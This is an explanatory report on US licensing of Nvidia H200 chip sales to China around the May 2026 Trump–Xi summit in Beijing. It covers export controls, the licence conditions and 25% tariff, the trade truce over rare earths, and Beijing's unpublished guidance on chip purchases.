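# Nvidia H200 chip sales and the US executives at the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Beijing

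## The chips, the export controls and the trade truce before the summit

The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) from the US company Nvidia. By the time US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the US government was allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. The US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered, according to Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese central government had not yet let the firms buy the chips, because it wanted their investment to stay with domestic industry. For most of the previous three years, the obstacle had instead been US rules, which kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies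 that wanted them.

### What an AI chip does, and where the H200 stands

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and building and using the model consist mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers. A chip like the H200 performs many of these operations at once, and a data centre links thousands of these chips so that they work as one machine. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire names two properties that determine how useful a chip is for this work. The first is the number of calculations it completes per second, which US rules express as total processing performance (TPP), or trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The second is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move on and off the chip each second.

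Training, which builds a model from data, needs plenty of both processing power and memory bandwidth. A developer runs a huge number of chips at once for a long time. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Inference, which runs the finished model for users, takes less calculation per query, and memory bandwidth often matters more than processing power. A chip with a weak processor and fast memory can therefore be poor for training but very good for inference.

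Nvidia built the H20 on that pattern. It belongs to the same chip generation as the H200, called Hopper, but Nvidia cut its processing power to fit under the US limits for China and left it with strong memory. The H200, released in 2024, was not cut down in this way. Nvidia lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That last figure assumes a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Without it, the figure halves, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, while the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the ratio at almost six.

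The H200's gap with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is harder to pin down because it depends on the task and on who makes the estimate. Nvidia has advertised a thirtyfold advantage for Blackwell in inference. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that this figure compared Blackwell at its best with Hopper at its worst. Nvidia used 4-bit numbers for Blackwell and 8-bit numbers for the H200 (fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less precise). It also assumed larger networks of Blackwell chips than most tasks require, and measured performance per chip although an H200 costs less. After adjusting for these differences, the institute found that the two perform nearly equally per dollar on many inference tasks. Blackwell leads by up to five times on the tasks that suit it best, and by about 1.5 times in training.

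By these estimates, a Chinese laboratory with enough H200s could match a US training cluster by spending about 50% more. The estimates date from December 2025 and assume 8-bit training. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips handle directly and Hopper chips such as the H200 do not, an H200 cluster would deliver only about a fifth as much performance per dollar as a Blackwell one. The H200 was a generation old, but US companies still used it. At the time of the estimates, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips.

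### Export controls from 2022 to December 2025

An export control is a rule that forbids a company to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. BIS may review an application under a presumption of denial, which means refusing it unless there is a strong reason to grant it, or case by case, which means judging it on its merits. A change from the first standard to the second can make a practically unobtainable chip saleable even though it stays on the control list. Some controls apply to goods based on their technical performance, while others apply to particular buyers, whom BIS names on its Entity List.

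In October 2022 the administration of President Joe Biden barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Brooke Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the aim was to keep advanced processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. McGuire describes a much broader aim, to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. A sale to a commercial buyer such as Alibaba may be acceptable under the first aim but would undermine the second.

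Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, first the A800, a cut-down A100, then the H800 and, after the US government broadened the rules in October 2023, the H20. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. The Chinese company Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips that year. The H200's performance was almost ten times the US threshold, so the controls kept it out of China from the day it went on sale.

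After returning to office in January 2025, Trump at first tightened the controls further. On 9 April 2025 his administration sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and chips of equivalent performance, which in effect stopped the sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis from that summer, notes that the letter went out on the day the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, and that no published regulation had since made the restriction permanent. A restriction imposed only by letter is easy to relax, whether or not the administration intended that.

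The administration relaxed the H20 restrictions within about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and on 14 July the company announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. Officials argued that a fixed ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei's chips became good enough. Lutnick said the purpose was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. Rhodium, a research firm, describes this as a change from a "freeze-in-place" policy, which holds China at a set level of computing power, to a "sliding scale", which permits better chips as Chinese chips improve. In August the US government added a condition with no obvious precedent, that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales and from sales of a comparable chip by Nvidia's rival AMD. Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from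 buying the H20.

That autumn, during trade negotiations with China, Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Blackwell that Nvidia had in mind for the Chinese market. The remaining option was the H200, which fell between the B30A and the weaker chip that China did not want. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government's share would be 25% this time, and the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. Trump excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and wrote that Xi had "responded positively", according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Nvidia called the decision "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" in a statement that DW quoted.

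This announcement came eight months after the letter that stopped sales of a chip about one sixth as powerful. BIS gave the new policy legal form on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

China also controlled exports of rare earths, a group of elements that manufacturers need for the strong magnets used in motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing. In early April 2025 Beijing added seven of them to its export control list. It then held back licences for rare earths and magnets after BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. According to Rhodium, the shortage threatened production lines around the world. China's licensing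 system worked much like the American one, and it covered goods that US industry could not quickly replace.

Members of Trump's cabinet contradicted each other on whether Washington released the H20 in exchange for magnets. After talks in London, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that there would be no trade of chips for rare earths. In July, Lutnick suggested that the H20 decision had been such a concession, and officials said for the first time that they had meant the original ban as a bargaining chip. They gave that explanation only after the administration had reversed itself, when it was convenient, so it proves little about what anyone intended in April. Rhodium nevertheless reads the reversal as an implicit admission that China's pressure had worked, and the order of events fits that reading.

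The pattern returned in the autumn on a larger scale. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On 9 October China announced new rare-earth controls that would apply worldwide. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate, and the United States dropped the 100% tariff (TVB News, *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal*, 2025).

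The main suspensions, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and later Chinese announcements set them out, ran in parallel:

| Area | China suspended | The United States suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The rare-earth controls of 9 October 2025; measures against US firms on its export control and "unreliable entity" lists | The Affiliates Rule |
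| Tariffs | An additional 24% on US goods, keeping 10% | An additional 24% on Chinese goods, keeping 10% |
| Shipping | Special port fees on US-linked vessels | Port fees and other measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries |

China also agreed to end its investigations of US semiconductor companies and to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users. The White House described these licences as the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. That description is generous, because a general licence waives a control without repealing it, and Beijing could withdraw the waiver much faster than the United States could build mines and refineries.

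The White House listed no change to the performance limits on AI chips among the American commitments under the truce. Trump announced his decision on the H200 separately, more than five weeks later. The White House specified how many soybeans China would buy, at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years, but it listed no Chinese commitment to buy chips. So when the H200s failed to arrive in China, Washington could not say that China had broken a promise under the truce.

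Most of the suspensions were to last until about 10 November 2026, six months after the presidents met in Beijing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, listed China's mineral restrictions among the main American concerns at that meeting, and US semiconductor controls among the main Chinese ones. On 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying the extension was meant to see whether the two sides "could do a bigger deal".

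China put its side of the extension, including the waivers for critical minerals, into effect in November, gCaptain reported in *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). On the US side, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

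The tariff half of the bargain has meanwhile become less certain. US courts struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Washington has said it will replace them under a different statute, and Beijing has reserved the right to adjust its own tariffs in response. In September the two sides proposed a $60 billion package of mutual tariff cuts, but it was still unfinished in early November. Later that month, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new US curbs on AI chips as a further strain.

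Trump and Xi had planned to meet in Beijing in April 2026 but postponed the summit to May after war broke out with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Who are the tech executives flying to China with Trump* (2026). The war was then expected to be on the agenda along with trade and Taiwan. By the time Trump reached Beijing, the BIS rule that made H200 sales possible had been in force for four months.

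## How an H200 gets a US licence for China

Nvidia still needs a licence to sell the H200 in China, because the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 15 January 2026 left the chip on the control list. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how BIS reviews applications. It offers case-by-case review if the chip stays below two technical limits and the exporter certifies a list of facts about supply, buyers and testing. Applications without the certifications remain subject to a presumption of denial. BIS and the other agencies that review licences can still refuse an application that meets all the conditions.

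Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the official reason for the policy change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He argued that export controls should change as technology does, and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His argument depends largely on what the conditions are and whether anyone can enforce them.

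### Measuring the chip

BIS sets one limit on total processing performance (TPP) and another on memory bandwidth. Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, which put a tariff on chips like the H200, gives the full formula for TPP in its annex:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can complete per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also exclude any speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic.

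The H200 data sheet (Nvidia, 2023) lists a headline figure of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which includes sparsity. Without sparsity, the chip performs 1,979 trillion. This number already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so multiplying it by the bit length gives the TPP: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Case-by-case review requires a TPP below 21,000, so the H200 qualifies, at about a quarter below the limit. It would not qualify if BIS counted sparsity, because its TPP would then be 31,664 (3,958 × 8).

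Memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lists the H200 at 4,800.

A Blackwell chip fails both tests. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) describes a server whose eight Blackwell chips together perform 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity and have 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Each chip therefore performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000, and has 8,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a server vendor's guide, gives the same figures for a single chip. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives approximate figures for the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell that Trump declined to release in 2025, and for the newer B300.

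| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, standard (SXM) version | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| H200 NVL, a lower-power version | 13,364 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS needs the processing limit because a rule on memory bandwidth alone would not exclude the B30A, whose memory is slower than the H200's.

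BIS seems to have set the limits to fit an AMD chip, the MI325X, which scores just under 21,000. It names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. Nvidia could speed up the H200 somewhat and stay within the limits, but an applicant has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

### Supply at home and the 50% cap

Nvidia must state in its application how many H200s it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use there, allowing for normal lead times. This requirement covers orders for all of Nvidia's advanced chips, including Blackwells. Nvidia must also certify that the Chinese orders will not divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for US users.

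The promise about factory capacity is hard to check. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for Hopper and Blackwell, so capacity used for new H200s could in principle be used for Blackwell chips. To check the certification, BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made, and for whom, without the Chinese orders. H200s already in Nvidia's stock don't raise this problem, but a large order would probably require new production.

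The cap on volume is more exact. The total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first US sale to the date of the application. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to US customers:

- US total: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP
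- Ceiling for China and Macau: half of that, or 7.916 billion TPP
- Ceiling in chips: 7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000 H200s

If Nvidia had already exported 200,000 chips, it could apply for another 300,000. In its introduction to the rule, BIS expresses the cap in shipments instead of TPP. Both give the same limit as long as every chip has the same TPP. They would differ if BIS let Nvidia pool the two versions of the H200, because the TPP cap would then cover about 592,000 of the weaker NVL chips.

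The count is cumulative, so every H200 Nvidia has sold in the US since 2024 still counts towards the cap. The cap will probably rise slowly from now on, because Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in the three months to 26 April, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). The cap also discourages Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, because a chip with no US sales would have a cap of zero.

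Outsiders cannot check the cap from Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia reports revenue by where its customers are headquartered and warns that the chips may go elsewhere. On that basis, US customers provided $63.8 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue for the quarter. But a US cloud company may install its chips in Europe or Asia, and those chips should not count towards the cap. BIS has to rely on the shipping records of Nvidia and its resellers.

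### Promises about the users

The hardest conditions to enforce concern people in China whom Nvidia does not control. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. None of these barred parties may use the chips remotely either, which matters because several likely buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, rent out computing power to other companies.

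Nvidia must therefore collect information from the buyer and pass it to BIS. The buyer describes its physical security and its "Know Your Customer" procedures, the checks it uses to identify who is renting its chips and to screen out barred parties. Nvidia must also list the intended cloud users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters there. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly every customer using the chips. It also goes out of date quickly, because cloud companies constantly gain and lose customers.

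The licence conditions also cover models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer such a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. The buyer also may not give military users or other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Without these limits, a military laboratory could have a cloud company train a model on H200s and then take the model, without obtaining the chips itself.

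The restriction on weights, if read literally, conflicts with ordinary practice in Chinese AI. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, and no licence application could list everyone who uses them. Even a buyer that keeps its weights private would struggle to ensure that no military employee uses its chatbot through an ordinary account. BIS would also have to establish which chips had trained a given model, and the weights file contains no reliable record of that.

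BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it does not specify any. US officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. An inspection could confirm that the H200s were still in their racks, but it would reveal much less about who had been using them. For most of these conditions, BIS relies on the buyer's own account, passed on by a seller that profits from the deal.

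Around 21 January 2026, US officials told Nvidia they would approve a licence for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two weeks later Nvidia had still not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* reported that Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. That position is understandable, since Nvidia cannot police a Chinese cloud service. But Nvidia signs the certifications, and if it cannot answer for the users, BIS has no other American party to hold responsible.

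Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that Commerce had worked out the terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

### Through a US laboratory

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and if Nvidia shipped the chips directly from there, BIS would still apply the presumption of denial.

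The same presumption applies to sales to Chinese companies in other countries. Alibaba could seek H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou under the easier review, but not for one in Singapore. This is odd if the aim is to track the chips, because US officials could probably inspect the Singapore data centre more easily.

Before any shipment leaves for China, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' technical specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no Chinese owner and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and checks that processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application. Nvidia then submits the laboratory's certificate to BIS. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use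 it then lose the easier review until they find another, so the government can halt sales quickly without changing the rule.

Testing is the easiest condition to verify, but it addresses one of the smaller risks. It would catch a chip faster than Nvidia had declared, but it cannot show who will use the chip in China. Its larger practical effect is to bring Taiwanese chips through US customs, where the government can collect a duty on them.

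### The 25% tariff

Trump created that duty by proclamation on 14 January 2026, and it took effect on the same day as the BIS rule. He acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors* (2026) sets a 25% tariff on a very narrow group of chips, defined by two technical bands. The standard H200 falls in the band for chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls in the other band.

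Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt from the 25% tariff. Trump excluded imports for large US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industrial uses and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Nvidia states in its quarterly report that any H200 sold under the programme will incur the tariff when it enters the United States for the inspection the licence requires.

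The duty is a percentage of the chips' value at the border. Take a shipment of 1,000 H200s and assume a customs value of $30,000 each, a round number chosen for the arithmetic:

- Value of the shipment: 1,000 × $30,000 = $30 million
- Duty: 25% of $30 million = $7.5 million
- Cost including duty: $37.5 million, or $37,500 per chip

When Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he presented the 25% as the government's share of the sales. A 25% tariff may raise less than that, because customs officers generally value goods at the price paid when they are sold for export to the United States, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If a chip were valued at $20,000 on entry and Nvidia then sold it for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price. Nvidia and its customers would have to agree on who bore the cost.

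Two ordinary ways of avoiding the duty are unavailable. US customs usually refunds most of the duty when an importer re-exports goods (known as drawback), but Trump ruled this out for these chips. Companies can also re-export goods from a foreign trade zone, which US law treats as outside the customs territory for duty purposes, but BIS requires the laboratory to test the chips inside the customs territory.

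The NVL version of the H200 may avoid the tariff. Its TPP is about 13,364, below the tariff band's floor of 14,000, and on the published numbers it would still qualify for the easier review. However, Nvidia says every H200 will incur the duty and makes no exception for the NVL.

### The ban on export taxes

The government has a good reason to collect its money at the point of import. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it held that the government may not tax goods in the course of export even if it taxes domestic goods in the same way. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it struck down a port charge on exports because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the port. The Export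 Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, also forbids fees for licence applications.

The 15% share of H20 revenue that the administration demanded in August 2025 conflicted directly with both prohibitions, because the government would have taken a percentage of export sales in return for permission to export. The H200 tariff has a stronger legal basis, because Customs collects it on goods entering the country under a statute that clearly authorises restrictions on imports. The court rulings against Trump's emergency-powers tariffs concerned a different law.

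If the tariff were challenged, the outcome would depend on how far a court looked beyond its label as an import duty. The government could cite *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the manufacture of cheese that the maker intended to export. That tax fell on the cheese before it entered the stream of exports, and the government could argue that a duty at the border does the same. But the cheese tax applied whatever the destination, whereas the H200 tariff depends largely on where the chip is going. A chip for a large data centre in Texas enters free of the tariff, while an identical chip bound for Shanghai does not. The government also doesn't refund the tariff when the chip leaves. A challenger would argue that the tariff is therefore an export tax, collected a few days before the chip is exported.

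The government has a partial answer, because the tariff is not purely a charge on exports, even if exports to China are its main target. Trump's exemption for data centres covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. An established US company that imports H200s for a smaller site might have to pay, unless another exemption applied or the Commerce Secretary granted one.

The national-security finding is also open to question. Trump says importing these chips threatens national security when the imports do not help build up the US technology supply chain, yet the chips bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires it. Still, judges tend to defer to such findings, and the Supreme Court has read section 232 broadly, allowing a president to charge fees on imported oil in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). The export clause therefore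 looks like the more serious problem. The company that pays the duty is best placed to raise it, and Nvidia has little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets it sell.

### The licensed buyers and their quotas

BIS does not publish individual licences, so most public information about them comes from Nvidia's disclosures and unnamed sources. In late February 2026 Nvidia announced that it had a licence to ship a small number of H200s to customers in China, subject to US inspection and the 25% duty, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick in a letter on 5 May how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had reached China.

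Reuters gave the fullest account on 14 May, the first day of the summit, reporting that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. IntelliNews' *Washington approves Nvidia sales as Trump visits Beijing* (2026) took the approvals as a sign of easing tension, timed to Trump's arrival. The report's timing is weak evidence for that, because Nvidia had been receiving licences since February.

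Each cleared customer may buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which drew on the Reuters report. Officials had been considering this quota since at least early March, when Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that AMD's comparable chips would count towards the same limit. The quota is not in the January rule, so BIS can evidently add terms to individual licences beyond those in the public text.

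Ten buyers using their full quotas would take at most 750,000 chips. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia could export that many only if it had shipped at least 1.5 million H200s for use in the United States. At the illustrative value of $30,000 per chip, the duty would be at most about $5.6 billion. In the quarterly report, Nvidia still described its licences as covering "small amounts" for specific customers, and it had earned no revenue from them.

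Some of the cleared firms, including the computer maker Lenovo and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, are distributors, and Chinese customers may buy through them instead of directly from Nvidia, according to Quartz (2026). Lenovo confirmed that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's licence. Distributors make the sales easier to organise, but they also make the licence conditions harder to oversee, because Nvidia's certifications concern the final recipient of the chips. Nvidia may therefore have to vouch for the security and customer checks of a company with which it has no contract. It is also unclear whether a chip that Lenovo sells to Tencent would count against Lenovo's quota, Tencent's or both.

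After the summit, *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, named the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE as further approved buyers of the H200. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft had clearance to use rival AMD chips. ZTE's approval is striking because the system relies so heavily on the buyer's word, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to illegally sending US technology to Iran and to misleading the investigators.

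## How Beijing decides whether H200s may enter

A US licence lets Nvidia ship H200s to a Chinese buyer, but the buyer also needs its own government's permission to bring them into mainland China. BIS, the US export-control office, publishes its licence conditions, including the formula for measuring a chip's performance, but the Chinese government has published no rule on the H200. Chinese officials tell companies in meetings and letters what they may buy, and most of what outsiders know about these instructions comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

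### The agencies and their instructions

The first approvals, in January 2026, suggest how Chinese agencies divide the work. The industry and commerce ministries approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the AI laboratory DeepSeek while the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was still deciding on conditions, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reported that by August every purchase needed separate NDRC approval.

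| Body | Reported part in decisions on Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| NDRC | Sets the conditions and rules on each H200 purchase |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Approved the January purchases; passes instructions to technology firms |
| Ministry of Commerce | Approved the January purchases |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Questions Nvidia about security; tells firms to halt orders |
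| General Administration of Customs | Tells customs agents whether the chips may enter |

A firm that wants H200s must state how many it needs and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that the firm must also explain why a Chinese chip will not do. Nobody outside the government knows what explanation is sufficient. The NDRC seems to ask mainly whether the buyer could manage without the H200, whereas BIS asks mainly who will use it.

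Chinese regulators call this kind of unpublished instruction "window guidance". Global Trade Alert's *China ban on the purchase of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chips* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, links to a list of similar Chinese steps. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the list has four entries on foreign AI or gaming chips, all of which use the word "reportedly". Officials can drop an unpublished instruction without repealing anything, and a foreign government would struggle to challenge it. That flexibility means Chinese companies have to plan data centres without knowing which chips they will be able to buy.

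### The H20 in 2025

Beijing first used these methods on a large scale against the H20, the weaker chip that the Trump administration released for sale in July 2025. On 31 July the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, which cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as having revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors.

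A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fine that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for Nvidia. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC had opened a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled against the company less than two months later. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many private firms became wary of buying them. Nvidia's customers knew of this precedent when the CAC summoned Nvidia.

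The unpublished instructions went further. The CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders, and the NDRC then asked firms to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. The CAC acted within a week of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", which senior Chinese officials found insulting. The insult may explain why the CAC acted so quickly, but it cannot explain why the policy has lasted more than a year. Chinese officials had already been urging firms to choose domestic chips over the H20 since at least September 2024.

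By August 2025, a range of firms had received letters about the H20. Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says the letters strongly discouraged using the chips, especially for government and security work, but did not ban them outright. Some letters asked firms why they bought H20s instead of local chips, whether they had to, and whether they had found security problems in the H20s. The NDRC's demands about the H200 a year later closely resembled the first two questions.

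Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the CAC told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several firms had planned to buy tens of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report* said regulators had concluded that Chinese processors now matched both this chip and the H20. That claim would be harder to make about the H200, which is much more powerful.

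### The H200 from December 2025 to the summit

After Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, Chinese regulators met with technology companies and considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Chinese firms had orders that month for more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reported. At that price, the orders came to about $54 billion.

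Beijing's instructions changed repeatedly in January. Early in the month officials asked companies to suspend their orders. On 8 January Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) reported that China would soon admit some H200s for commercial use but bar them from the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. Within a week, as Washington completed its approval, customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter. Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

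The directive left the meaning of "necessary" open, and a report carried by WHBL, a US radio station, called it "deliberately vague". The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials would approve purchases in special circumstances, such as for university research and development laboratories. Two days after the meetings, Nikkei Asia reported that Beijing was drafting rules to limit the total number of advanced foreign chips that Chinese firms could buy (cited in Çelebi, 2026, *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions*).

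In the last week of January, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang was visiting China, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* quoted sources who said officials had not settled the conditions, and another who said the licences were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning them into orders. Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had heard nothing about the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

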